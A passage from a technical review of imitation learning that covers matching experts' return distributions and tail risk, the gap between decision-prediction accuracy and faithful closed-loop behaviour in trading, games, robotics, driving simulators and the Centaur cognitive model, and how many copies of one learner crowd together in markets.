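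They also questioned the original finding. Using the same GAIL program, they did not see such poor tails. They pointed out that the policy is the only source of randomness in these tasks, so they added noise. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, they multiplied the force of one of the two pushes by a random whole number from 0 to 8 with probability 0.2. Their own method, risk-sensitive GAIL, compares the learner with the expert on the average plus a weighted expected shortfall.

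| CartPole, higher is better | Average score | Average in the worst 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 333 | 294 |
| GAIL | 296 | 109 |
| RAIL | 315 | 163 |
| Risk-sensitive GAIL | 319 | 208 |

GAIL reached 89% of the expert's average score but only 37% of its score in the worst runs. This is better evidence than the 2017 table because it covers both averages and worst runs, over ten repetitions of training. Risk-sensitive GAIL closed about half of the gap in the worst runs, but its advantage over the other methods was less certain across the four tasks. Lacotte and colleagues call that advantage statistically significant only when they average the ten best of the last hundred policies, chosen separately for each measure. On Pendulum, another balancing task, no method came close to the expert.

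Learning about tails takes more recordings because only the runs in the tail are informative. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 expert runs, of which 30 fell in the worst 30%; only five would have fallen in the worst 5%. They also proved that if the occupancy measures of learner and expert differ by δ, their expected shortfalls over the worst fraction α can differ by at least δ/α, which is 20δ for the worst 5%. The theorem doesn't cover a learner whose occupancy measure matches the expert's exactly (δ = 0), but the pool shows that a large gap can remain even then.

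### Experts that remember

According to Lazzati and Metelli, RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL share a limitation that better training cannot remove. Both search for a memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. Such a policy can't always match an expert's return distribution, even though it can match any expert's occupancy measure by taking each action, in each state and at each step, as often as the expert does on average.

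Their Proposition 3.2 proves this with runs of three decisions. Each run first moves at random to one of two equally likely states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Both states then lead to the same final state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The expert takes the rewarded action only if it has received no reward so far, so its total reward is always 1.

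A memoryless learner's choice in the final state can't depend on whether it has already received a reward. If it takes the rewarded action with probability b, its total reward is 0 with probability (1 − b)/2, 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 with probability b/2. Setting b to one half matches the expert's occupancy measure and its average of 1. But a quarter of the learner's runs then end with no reward, unlike any of the expert's. No choice of b makes the totals match, because half of the learner's runs always end 1 away from the expert's total.

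The expert's memory made its second payment offset the first, so the two payments had negative covariance. The learner lost that covariance, and its outcomes were more spread out than the expert's. In the pool, each expert's days reinforced one another, so the learner lost a positive covariance and its outcomes were less spread out. A learner without the expert's memory can therefore have a larger or smaller tail than the expert, depending on whether the expert's later decisions offset its earlier ones or add to them.

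Stop-loss rules, common in trading, depend on memory in the same way. Suppose an expert wins or loses $1 a day with equal chances, and stops for the rest of the year if its total loss reaches $30. It stops early in 5.8% of 250-day years. A learner that can't see its running total always trades, because trading is by far the expert's more likely action on every date. The learner agrees with the expert on about 98.5% of decisions, and both have an average gain of zero. But the expert never loses more than $30, while the learner loses more than that in 2.5% of years. In the worst 1% of years, the expert loses $30 and the learner loses about $42 on average. Sampling the learner's actions would hardly help, since the expert is still trading in at least 94% of runs on every date.

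Human experts may often behave this way. Muni, Derman and colleagues make a similar objection from behavioral economics in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* Standard methods assume that an expert maximizes its average return and ignores the past, but people are sensitive to risk and draw on past experience.

### Adding the running total to the state

Lazzati and Metelli aim to match the whole return distribution rather than just the average and one expected shortfall. They measure the difference between distributions by the Wasserstein distance. For two equally large sets of runs, this is the average gap between paired returns when each set is sorted from worst to best and the runs are paired in order. For the two traders in the first table, five pairs differ by $8,000 and one by $40,000, so the distance over 100 pairs is $800.

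If the Wasserstein distance is ε, the average returns differ by at most ε, and the expected shortfalls over the worst fraction α differ by at most ε/α. The second limit is larger because the gaps average ε over all pairs, but they could all fall within the worst fraction α, where they would average ε/α. With ε = $800, the limit is $16,000 for the worst 5% and $80,000 for the worst 1%. The actual differences are $1,600 and $40,000. A small Wasserstein distance therefore protects only weakly against very rare losses, much like the earlier bound on rare events.

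A stricter distance would require far too many expert runs. Lazzati and Metelli consider total variation, which compares the probability of every possible total. In their worst case, with 11 states and five decisions, 9,999 expert runs can still leave an average distance of at least 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is compatible with the guarantee for log loss because that guarantee depends on log |Π|, which grows exponentially with the horizon if the learner may use any rule based on the whole history.

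Their solution is to give the policy one extra input, the reward it has accumulated so far. Suppose that in every state, at every step and for every running total, the learner takes each action as often as the expert does on average. The learner and expert start in the same state with a total of zero, so after one decision they have the same probability of reaching each combination of state and total. The same reasoning applies to every later decision, and after the last one the running total is the return. The learner and expert therefore have the same return distribution, even if the expert was remembering something other than the running total.

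The idea is older than its use in imitation learning. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits Bäuerle and Ott with showing in 2011 that a policy can minimize expected shortfall without remembering its full history if it keeps track of accumulated costs. If later rewards count for less, the policy has to rescale the running total at each step, as *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) explains. With a discount factor of 0.5, a gain of 1 becomes a running total of 2 at the next step, because rewards from then on count for half as much.

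In the stop-loss example, the running total is the input the learner was missing. Adding it also fixes the pool example if the reward is 1 for each day in the position. After the first day, the learner can infer from a total of 1 that it is copying an expert who holds, and from a total of 0 that it is copying one who doesn't.

Lazzati and Metelli turned this into two algorithms. Risk-sensitive behavior cloning (RS-BC) counts how often the expert took each action in each state with each running total of reward, then chooses actions with the same frequencies. Because there can be too many different totals to count, it rounds each reward to a multiple of θ. If the counts were perfect, the rounding would shift the return distribution by at most θ times the horizon.

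The second algorithm, RS-KT, requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. It estimates the expert's return distribution from the recordings, then uses linear programming to find the policy with the closest return distribution among those that use the running total. For a horizon of T decisions and an allowed error of ε, the number of runs it requires grows in proportion to T²/ε², regardless of the number of states or actions. The bound for RS-BC grows as T⁶/ε³ and also with the numbers of states and actions. For 250 decisions and an error of 1% of the largest possible return, T²/ε² is 10,000 and T⁶/ε³ is over ten trillion. Both bounds are upper limits, and the researchers think the sixth power may be too pessimistic, but RS-BC has no useful guarantee at that length.

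RS-KT needs fewer recordings because it copies much less of the expert's behavior. It matches only the expert's totals, so a policy that earned the same totals by trading on different days would fit equally well. Such a policy could reproduce the expert's tail exposure and still differ from the expert in frequency and persistence.

### Simulations and the known reward

To test the algorithms, Lazzati and Metelli generated 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five decisions per run, each with an expert that based its decisions on its history. They compared the algorithms with ordinary behavior cloning and with MIMIC-MD, a standard method that is also given the rules of the environment. The values are average Wasserstein distances from the expert's return distribution. Returns can range from 0 to 5.

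| Algorithm | 20 expert runs | 300 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

More data hardly helped the memoryless methods after 300 runs, while the other two methods kept improving. Under the ε/α rule, the averages over the worst 5% of runs can differ by up to 1.36 when the distance is 0.068, and by up to 0.1 when it is 0.005.

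The extra input can make imitation less accurate. When the expert was memoryless, plain behavior cloning did best, with a distance of 0.085 after 20 runs compared with 0.102 for RS-BC, because it had fewer probabilities to estimate. With coarser rounding (θ raised from 0.05 to 0.5), RS-KT's distance was 0.106 after 10,000 runs, worse than plain cloning. In environments with 300 states, RS-BC was still at 0.166 after 10,000 runs, hardly better than cloning at 0.174. The researchers did not run RS-KT there, but they estimated the expert's return distribution to within 0.008 and argue that RS-KT's error would be at most twice that.

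Both algorithms assume the expert's reward is known. This may be a mild assumption in trading, where profit and loss are recorded. A driver's reward, which mixes speed, comfort and safety, is much harder to write down. Knowing how the environment works, which RS-BC doesn't require, is a stronger assumption for a trader because it means having a correct model of the market.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that even when the reward is unknown, a moderate number of recordings is enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under every possible reward at once. However, they have no practical procedure for finding a policy that matches all those distributions. Their experiments use small invented environments and no human data, so they establish the mechanism without showing how much memory matters for real experts.

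### Learning the reward as well

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the reward is known. Their method infers the reward from recordings alone and treats it as random, so the same action in the same state can yield different rewards. To fit the reward, the method compares whole return distributions and measures how much more often the learner's return falls below each level than the expert's does. They report strong results on simulated robots and also tested the method on neurobehavioral recordings. But their policy still chooses actions based only on the current state, so the method does not resolve Lazzati and Metelli's objection.

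Inferring the reward also makes the expert's attitude to risk harder to identify. Someone who prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100 is cautious, but that choice doesn't reveal how cautious. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Lazzati and Metelli represented the attitude to risk as a utility function and found that recordings of behavior generally leave it partly undetermined. For example, a trader's record in one calm market may fit many attitudes to risk that would lead to different decisions in a crash. Recordings from several environments narrow the possibilities.

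A policy with a running total can still be hard to train by trial and error, because in Bäuerle and Ott's formulation the reward for avoiding a shortfall arrives only at the end of the run. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) spreads that reward over the run. Without discounting, each step's reward is the shortfall before the step minus the shortfall after it. A loss that takes the running total from $2 above the target to $1 below it gives a reward of −1 immediately, and the rewards over a run add up to the same final penalty. This makes risk easier to optimize, but the rewards don't show how much risk the expert would have taken.

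More recent work also supports the case for memory, and shows that the choice of target matters too. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) note that how often a single policy visits each state varies from run to run, and that controlling this variation generally requires a policy that uses its history. Their imitation task scores each run by the squared distance between its visiting frequencies and the expert's average ones. Applied to the pool, that score would favor a learner that holds the position for about 125 days in every run, although no expert in the pool ever does.

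## Does predicting decisions better make whole runs more faithful?

Developers who train several learners to imitate one expert usually keep the one that best predicts the expert's decisions. This makes sense only if better prediction also makes a learner's own runs more like the expert's. Few researchers have tested this by measuring both in the same learners. In some of their experiments, prediction and faithfulness improve together, while in others the best predictors produce the least faithful runs.

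### Market makers: better prediction, worse simulation

A market maker is a trader who offers both to buy and to sell an asset and earns the difference between the two prices. Hirano, Izumi and Sakaji (2022), in *Implementation of Actual Data for Artificial Market Simulation*, trained nine neural networks to imitate high-frequency market makers, whose computers place these orders very quickly. The training data came from the Japan Exchange Group and covered January to July 2015.

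The researchers scored each network twice. In the first test, the network received recorded market and trader states from August 2015, minute by minute, and predicted what the real market maker would do in the next minute. In the second, the network traded in an artificial market where simple hand-written rules controlled all the other traders. The researchers then compared the distribution of its orders with that of the real market makers. Both scores are Kullback–Leibler divergences, so lower is better.

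The correlation between the two scores was −0.80, so the networks that predicted better tended to behave less like market makers in the simulation. The networks ranged from about 378,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) to 7.9 million. The larger ones predicted better but did worse in the simulation, with a correlation above 0.85 between size and simulation error. The simplest network did best in the simulation, where it also beat a traditional market-making formula that was not trained on the data.

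A developer who chose the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have picked one of the worst simulators. But with only nine networks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.29 to −0.96. That interval also assumes the networks are independent observations, and several share most of their design. Size and design changed together, so the experiment can't show that size alone made the simulators worse.

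The artificial market may explain part of the result. Its other traders follow simple rules and see prices 100 steps late, so a large network that had learned real regularities of the 2015 market would meet unfamiliar inputs there even if its own orders had disturbed nothing. Examining the first minutes of each simulation could separate this explanation from the accumulation of the network's own errors. The artificial market is the cause if a network's orders are already wrong before they have had time to affect the market, while accumulating errors would let the orders start out right and get worse over time.

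### A game player on its teacher's situations and its own

In a first-person shooting game, a learner's own mistakes can lead it into new situations even when the rules and opponents stay the same. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate a scripted teacher in ViZDoom, a research version of the game Doom. The teacher uses the exact coordinates of its enemies, while the learner gets a short description of roughly where they are. Giving the teacher this description instead of the coordinates did not measurably reduce its accuracy.

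After training on 300 of the teacher's games, the learner chose the teacher's action in 98.4% of the situations the teacher encountered. In 60 games of its own, it chose the action the teacher would have chosen in only 88.8% of situations, an error rate seven times as high. These figures exclude decisions made after the ammunition ran out, when firing has no effect.

With an enemy in view and ammunition left, 49.2% of the descriptions of situations the learner met in those 60 games were not in its training data, compared with 8.0% of descriptions from teacher games held out of training. Its most common mistake was turning the wrong way. When the teacher would have turned right, the learner turned left about a fifth of the time.

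The game keeps running during each decision, so slow decisions could also have made the learner miss some of its shots. To rule this out, Shin and colleagues gave the teacher and the learner the same schedule of delays in 100 new games. The teacher's hit rate was still 5.8 percentage points higher than the learner's (95% interval 4.0 to 7.5).

They also retrained the learner on situations from its own games, labeled with the action the teacher would have taken. In the games with fixed delays, the original learner disagreed with the teacher on 22.7% of its own decisions and the retrained one on 14.9%. The retrained learner's share of hits was 3.1 percentage points higher. In a separate comparison, giving a learner the same number of extra decisions from the teacher's games did not help. It hit 77.2% of its shots, compared with 84.8% for the retrained learner.

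Agreement in the learner's situations was thus the better guide, as theory suggests. Shin and colleagues prove a bound on the learner's loss of the same form as the uTε′ bound of Ross and colleagues, where u is the loss from the worst possible mistake. But most mistakes cause much less loss. Across games, the correlation between the original learner's disagreement and its loss of accuracy was only 0.24, so disagreement accounted for about 6% of the variation. Disagreement was more useful for ranking two versions of the learner than for identifying the games that went badly.

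A second scene in the same game shows why a high score doesn't mean a run is faithful. The player has to reach armor at the end of a corridor, and the scripted teacher runs forward without shooting. On one of the two computers, the learner outscored this weak teacher by 4.6 points, though the interval ran from 0.1 to 10.2. Departing from the teacher may have helped the learner, and retraining it to agree with the teacher more often brought no measurable gain.

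### A robot that equals its expert at one speed

A learner's runs can match the expert's in one condition and differ in another. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026), a simulated humanoid robot picks up a small parcel, turns it and pushes it into a slot with 10 mm of clearance on each side. The expert is a scripted program. In its 297 successful demonstrations, the robot's movements after the grasp ranged from half to double the normal speed.

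The researchers trained the same network three times on these demonstrations, changing only the random starting values. The table gives each policy's success rate over 100 attempts, with the same starting positions for every policy.

| Policy | Normal speed | 1.5 times | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| Learner A | 100% | 91% | 53% |
| Learner B | 70% | 58% | 36% |
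| Learner C | 62% | 44% | 14% |

Learner A and the expert both had perfect records at normal speed, but Learner A fell 31 points behind at double speed (95% interval 18 to 44) and 16 points behind at half speed. Double speed was within the range of the demonstrations, so it was not new to the learner. An evaluator who tested only at normal speed would have had no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

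Extra demonstrations helped mainly at normal speed. As their number increased from 50 to 100 to 297, the success rate of Learner A's design rose from 27% to 44% to 100% at normal speed, but went from 46% to 44% to 53% at double speed. A developer who looked only at the normal-speed results would conclude that more data was solving the problem.

At double speed, Learner A lifted the parcel in all 100 attempts but failed 47 times, 35 of them because of misalignment in the slot. Enwerem and colleagues then let each policy grasp the parcel and had a shared controller repeat the expert's later hand movements. This succeeded 95 times after the expert's grasp and 64 times after Learner A's, so replacing the learner's later commands closed only part of the gap with the expert. The rest may come from how the parcel sat in the hand at the handover, or from what happened when it touched the slot.

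The study doesn't report how closely each learner matched the expert's decisions, so it can't show whether Learner A predicted the expert better than B and C did. The three learners had the same demonstrations, network design and training budget, yet their success at normal speed ranged from 62% to 100%, which shows how much results can vary by chance under the same training setup.

At double speed, Learner A succeeded and the expert failed from 11 of the 100 starting positions, while the expert succeeded and Learner A failed from 42. Overall success rates hide these differences because they partly cancel.

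### Why simulated drivers need the right crash rate

Developers of self-driving cars test them among simulated drivers, who have to be as dangerous as real ones. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* that if simulated cars keep different distances from one another than real cars do, the simulation can produce too few crashes and make the car under test look safer than it is. A car that also trains in such traffic may be badly prepared for the road.

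Crashes are so rare that ordinary prediction errors can cause far more of them than human drivers have. Yan and colleagues put the average for human drivers at about one crash per million miles. At 30 miles an hour, with a decision every 0.4 seconds, a million miles takes about 300 million decisions. If just one decision in ten million wrongly caused a crash, an error rate too small for any ordinary measure of decision match to detect, the simulated driver would have 30 extra crashes over the distance in which a person averages one.

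Near-misses are more common than crashes, so they give an evaluator more events to count. One measure is post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. A short interval means the two nearly collided.

The main network in NeuralNDE, a traffic simulator built by Yan and colleagues, is an early example of a model that reproduced normal driving accurately but crashed unrealistically often. It crashed too often because its training recordings, from a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, contained so few dangerous situations. The researchers therefore added a second network that steers vehicles out of predicted conflicts, and they let a conflict go ahead only with a certain probability.

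The complete simulator had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The researchers had adjusted the probability of letting conflicts through to fit real crash statistics, so this match is weaker evidence than the agreement on post-encroachment times, which they don't name among the quantities they fitted.

### What the Waymo score rewards

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, introduced in 2023, made this kind of comparison a public competition. According to *ECoSim* (2026), an entry controls up to 128 road users for eight seconds and produces 32 possible futures for each recorded scene. Nine features summarize how the road users behave. For each feature, the organizers turn the simulated futures into a histogram and find the probability it assigns to what really happened. The realism score is a weighted average of these probabilities.

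*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) groups the features into motion (such as speed and acceleration), interaction (including distance to the nearest object and collisions), and position on the road. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports that collisions and driving off the road carry extra weight because they are important for safety. It also found that the collision score usually rises as the collision rate falls.

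Even with extra weight, the score changes little in response to rare crashes. If a simulated car crashes in one of its 32 futures and the real car did not crash, the histogram still gives the real outcome a probability of 31/32, or 97%. A driver that crashed in 3% of eight-second scenes would be unusable on a road, but its collision score would be close to perfect.

When models differ greatly in quality, those with lower prediction error also have higher realism scores. Prediction error is usually measured by minADE, the average distance between the real path and the closest predicted path. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats minADE as a complement to the realism score, and *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports both for several models. Cars that simply keep their speed have a minADE of 7.51 meters and a realism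 score of 0.399. An older learned model, TrafficBots V1.5, has 1.88 meters and 0.699, and the 2026 paper's own model has 1.80 meters and 0.715. That model still trails the leaders mostly because of collisions and driving off the road, which is consistent with small errors building up over the eight seconds.

Among stronger models, a higher realism score does not always mean safer driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared SMART, a leading imitation model, with policies that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. Training rewarded those policies for reaching a destination and penalized them for crashing or leaving the road. One version also had to stay close to a behavior-cloned policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving. In the collision test, each policy drove one car among vehicles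 that replayed their recorded paths, and the researchers counted the collisions it caused.

| Policy | Human driving data | Realism score | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a cloned guide | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |

SMART was the most realistic by Waymo's measure but caused more than twice as many collisions as the second policy. SMART learned only from human driving, whereas the self-play policies practiced avoiding crashes, so this is not a comparison of two imitators. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so SMART caused about six collisions per hour of driving. That is far above the rate for human drivers, although the other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not get out of the way.

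More human data made SMART safer. It caused a collision in 25.0% of scenes with 10 minutes of recordings, 12.5% with 30 minutes, 6.9% with three hours and 3.3% with 30 hours. The collision rate roughly halved at each step and again with the full 52 days, but the later halvings took far more data.

Policies with similar average crash severity can also differ in the share of their crashes that are severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by the change in speed at impact, which averaged 2.10 meters per second for self-play alone and 1.78 for self-play with a cloned guide. But 23.3% of the self-play-only policy's crashes exceeded 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 2.0% of the guided policy's. The guided policy's published percentages are consistent with one severe crash in 51, so the true ratio between the two rates is uncertain.

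For these reasons, some researchers now report crashes separately. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports the rates of collisions, driving off the road and traffic violations alongside the Waymo score. It calculates these rates over all moving vehicles, whereas the challenge scores only a selected subset.

### Centaur and its critics

Psychologists have the same problem when they simulate people. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model of the same name on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. The model reads a description of the experiment and the person's choices so far, then predicts the next choice.

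On people held out of training, Centaur's average log loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the specialized models about 57%. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had a specialized model for comparison.

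Binz and colleagues also had Centaur take part in experiments by itself, feeding its own choices back to it as the record, and called this a much stronger test. One of these experiments was the horizon task, in which a participant chooses between two slot machines. After four choices dictated by the experimenter, the participant makes either one free choice or six. People try the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree.

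Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) reran the horizon task in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* and reached a different conclusion. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialized model did. But when Centaur played by itself, the number of remaining choices did not affect its play the way it affects people's, and it did not come to favor the better machine as people do.

The two teams looked at different statistics. Binz and colleagues compared the distributions of rewards and of a fitted measure of how strongly a player is drawn to the unfamiliar machine. Namazova and colleagues tracked the share of best choices from trial to trial. The findings may be compatible, because a simulation could match both distributions and still get the order of events wrong. But to show how people learn during the task, simulated participants need to match the trial-by-trial share of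 best choices.

Namazova and colleagues found the sharpest contrast in a reversal task. For 50 trials, one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the payout rates swap. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama, the language model it was built from, but Llama adapted to the swap more convincingly when both played by themselves. In some runs Centaur never changed machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random.

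Copying recent choices is a likelier explanation than always taking the most likely action, which the sampling temperature of 1 rules out. When Centaur predicts a participant's choices, the record includes the participant's switches between machines and Centaur only has to continue the pattern, but when it plays by itself, it has no one else's switches to follow.

The "participant" in the reversal task was a simple learning model whose data the researchers had generated, so the result shows only that Centaur failed to behave like that model. The horizon task used human data, as did a third test, in which participants sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur, which had not trained on card sorting, predicted people's choices in this test less well than a specialized model did. When it sorted cards by itself, it made many more errors than people, both by sticking to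 an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

The closest thing to a reply came in September 2026, from a team that included several of Centaur's creators and one of these critics. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) accept that such models diverge from human behavior in places. They argue that a simulator can still help find theories, because it only has to reproduce the patterns that distinguish one theory from another.

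To test this, they had an automated system search for theories of how people choose between two products described by up to five ratings. The system started with two textbook theories. Over 25 rounds, it designed experiments, ran them on Centaur and rewrote whichever theory fitted worse. The researchers then tested the final theories on ten experiments with people. The better one predicted the share of people choosing each product with a typical error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 and 40 for the textbook theories. Theories that the same system had found by experimenting on people were off by about 13 points, but it had derived them from those same ten experiments.

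This is good evidence that an imperfect simulator can help, but it doesn't answer the critics' main objection. Namazova and colleagues had found the problem in how one choice affects the next. Jagadish and colleagues point out that the trials in their task are independent and participants get no feedback, so these effects never arise. They recommend using human participants when an experiment differs greatly from Centaur's training data or when the competing theories make similar predictions.

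### When the two measures move together and when they part

If a learner's choices don't affect what it sees next, it meets the same situations as the expert. In the notation of Ross and colleagues, d(learner) equals d(expert), so the error rates ε and ε′ are equal. Errors can't lead to further errors, and better prediction must make behavior more faithful on average, as in the product-choice task. How often the learner takes each action still depends on how it turns its probabilities into actions.

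When choices do affect later situations, prediction accuracy is most useful for ruling out poor learners. A simulated car that can't predict where traffic will go in the next second will also fail over eight seconds. Prediction accuracy becomes less useful as learners improve, because their remaining errors increasingly occur in situations the expert's recordings don't cover.

The Doom player has an overall error rate of 11.2% in its own games, where nearly half of the descriptions it encounters are unfamiliar. If it errs on 1.6% of the familiar ones, the same rate as in the teacher's situations, it must err on about 21% of the unfamiliar ones. Removing every error on familiar descriptions would then lower the overall rate only to 10.4%. A developer could therefore raise agreement on the teacher's situations from 98.4% to 100% and see almost no improvement in play.

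A learner can predict decisions more accurately yet produce less faithful runs when its extra accuracy comes from information supplied by the expert's own actions. Examples are the record of a person's recent choices that Centaur uses and the trading history in the investor study by He and colleagues. In a free run, the learner has to generate this information through its own actions.

A developer can check for this before running any simulation by hiding the record of past actions from two models and measuring their prediction errors again. If the more accurate model loses its lead, the lead came from the expert's record and may disappear when the model runs on its own. The test identifies the cases where a ranking by prediction error is least trustworthy. It doesn't prove that the other model will behave better, because the expert may really use past actions to decide.

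Prediction accuracy and whole-run faithfulness also diverge when a run's outcome depends on a few decisions that barely affect the average, such as a driver's one chance to avoid a crash or the turning points where distilled reasoning models start to loop. It therefore makes sense to use prediction error to reject bad candidates with little effort, then let the rest act on their own in all the conditions they will face. Each trained copy needs its own test, since three robots from the same training recipe differed by 38 percentage points at normal speed.

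## What changes when many copies of a learner act at once?

A developer with one faithful learner can run a hundred copies almost as easily as one. Each copy may act as often as the expert and hold positions for as long, but the copies may all act on the same day, so together they can behave very differently from a hundred experts.

Suppose 100 traders each hold a risky position on 10% of days. If they decide independently, the number holding it on a given day averages 10, with a standard deviation of

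√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

If the traders are copies that respond alike, either all of them hold the position or none do. The average number holding it is still 10, because all 100 hold it on one day in ten, but the standard deviation is 30.

Most groups of learners fall between these extremes. For n traders who each hold the position with probability p, and whose decisions have a correlation of ρ between any two traders, the variance of the number N holding it is

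Var(N) = n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 100 traders, a correlation of only 0.01 nearly doubles the variance of their combined total compared with independent traders, raising the standard deviation from 3 to 4.2. With 10,000 traders, the same correlation raises it from 30 to about 300. A correlation too weak to notice between two copies can account for most of the variance in a large group's total.

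### How shared training makes copies agree

Copies that see the same news tend to act together. Suppose a market signal appears on one day in ten. The expert holds the position with probability 0.55 on those days and 0.05 on other days, or 10% overall. A hundred copies learn this rule exactly, and each draws its own random number to decide. The variance of their shared probability is 0.1 × 0.45² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0225. Dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.09, where p is the overall probability of 0.1, gives a correlation of 0.25 between any two copies' decisions.

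| 100 traders, each holding on 10% of days | Average number holding | Standard deviation | Average on the most crowded 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| Same signal, separate random draws | 10 | 15.2 | 59 |
| Same signal, always the most likely action | 10 | 30 | 100 |

The last column is the expected shortfall of crowding. In the bottom row, every copy takes the most likely action, so all of them hold the position on signal days and none hold it on other days. Each copy then agrees with an expert on 91% of days, compared with 86.5% when it draws its action at random. A developer who chose the most likely action for its higher agreement would double the group's standard deviation without changing how often each copy holds the position.

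A hundred human traders who all followed this rule would crowd together as much as the copies in the middle row. But people also trade for private reasons, such as a client's withdrawal, that the recordings may not show. A learner has to replace those reasons with random draws or ignore them. If it ignores them, it loses the variation that kept the experts from acting together.

Learners that train on the same recordings also share some of the same errors. Suppose 100 learners each estimate a probability from the same number of recorded days, with half of each learner's days common to the whole group and the other half unique to that learner. The errors of any two estimates then have a correlation of 0.5. The error of the group's average estimate is typically 71% as large as one learner's error, compared with 10% if the learners had no recordings in common. Adding more learners hardly reduces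 it further, because the error from the shared data is the same for every learner and doesn't average out.

Giving copies different instructions may not make them choose differently either. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes an experiment by Steven Edwards, who had a language model pick stocks as 100 investors with different philosophies. A subset of 25 investors reproduced 88% of the full group's selection, which overlapped by 92% with the model's picks when it was given no philosophy. The picks leaned toward very large technology companies. This evidence comes from an experiment in which the model named stocks from memory, which favors famous companies. Agents that each worked from their own data might differ more.

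### Prices that respond to orders

A learner trains on recordings of a market in which the expert was one trader among many. When many copies of the learner trade in that market, their combined orders change the prices that every copy sees next.

Suppose that for every 1% fall in a price, each copy sells enough stock to lower it by a further 0.008%. If bad news lowers the price by 1%, n copies turn that into a total fall D, where D = 1% + 0.008n × D. Solving for D gives

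D = 1% / (1 − 0.008n)

With one copy, the price falls 1.008%, which nobody could distinguish from 1% in a price record. With fifty copies it falls 1.7%, and with a hundred it falls 5%. At 125 copies the formula has no finite answer, although in a real market other investors would start buying at some point. Each copy follows the same rule however many there are, and that rule could match the expert's perfectly.

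Testing a trading program on past prices misses this effect, because past prices don't react to the program's trades. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, built a simulated market where prices do react. They fitted the demand of ordinary investors to data on ten US stocks, then let AI traders learn by trial and error how much of a stock to hold. As a benchmark, they calculated what a trader with full knowledge of the market would do.

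The AI traders made the market more efficient and reacted to signals in the right direction, but they fell short of the benchmark as their number or wealth grew. They reduced their positions too little as they became larger and raised them too much as the number of competitors grew. Each trader's experiments also added noise to the prices the others were learning from. An imitator that trains only on recordings doesn't experiment, so it wouldn't add that noise. But it would also have trouble adjusting as it became larger, because recordings of a small trader contain little information about the effect of large orders.

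Zhang and Yu (2026), in *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, used imitators to supply the missing reactions. They trained each imitator on a different kind of historical market, such as a rising or falling one. Another network combined the imitators' actions into a price that responds to trades. On data for a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, a trading policy that practiced in this simulator gave better protection in downturns than several traditional strategies. The method still depends on the imitators reacting realistically to orders missing from their training data.

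### When other players can exploit a learner

Prices respond mechanically, but a competitor can also study a learner and change strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Learners that copy players in equilibrium may not be in equilibrium themselves.

In a hypothetical market, two sellers each charge a high price and earn $10 a day. The market has a 1% chance of closing after each day. If one seller undercuts the other, it earns $15 that day, but its rival then starts a permanent price war in which neither earns more than $2 a day. Over the 100 days that the market lasts on average, undercutting would bring in at most 15 + 99 × 2 = $213, compared with $1,000 for keeping the price high. Neither seller undercuts, so the recordings contain no price war.

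Two learners could copy every recorded decision and still not learn to retaliate. If one learner keeps its price high whatever its rival does, a rival that undercuts it every day earns $1,500. The learners' value gap, or how much less they earn than the experts when everyone follows the learned policies, is zero. But their Nash gap, the most any one player could gain by abandoning its learned policy, is $500.

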